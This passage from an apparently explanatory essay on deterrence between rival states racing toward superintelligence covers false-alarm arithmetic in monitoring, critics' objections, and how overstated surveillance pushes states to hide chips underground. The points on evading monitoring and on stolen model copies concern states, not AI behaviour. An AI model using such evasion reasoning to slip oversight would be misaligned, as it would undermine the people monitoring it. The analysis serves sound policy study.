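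The danger of false alarms is easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a forbidden project, and that over 12 weeks the watching government would notice a real one 46 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent programme 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, it would notice 23 of the 50 real projects and wrongly suspect about 48 of the 950 innocent programmes. If it attacked after every alarm, about two out of three attacks would hit a country that had done nothing forbidden. A false alarm in a treaty dispute would lead to an angry exchange of notes, but a country attacked by mistake might well retaliate. Officials who believed their own government's inflated claims about its monitoring would be the most likely to order such an attack.

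Critics, including the policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, object that progress towards superintelligence is much harder to observe than a missile launch, and that nobody has settled how much progress would justify an attack. An attack could also come too late, because bombing a data centre after somebody has copied the model would reduce the owner's ability to run the model but would not destroy it.

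Defenders can reply that rivals need only a rough picture. A serious dash would probably take a large share of a country's best chips and involve thousands of people, any of whom might talk. Defenders can also argue that the fear of sabotage will exist with or without a written doctrine, so governments should make the situation safer. Both points have some force, but the first is weaker if better methods let a small team do the work on fewer chips.

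Overstating surveillance would create two further problems in such a standoff. If a government convinces its rival that it sees everything, the rival may take the government's silence about a project as permission. And a state that thinks its rival is watching closely and might attack on suspicion has good reason to spread its chips over many sites or bury them underground, which would make their use harder to monitor with the sensors the rival actually has.
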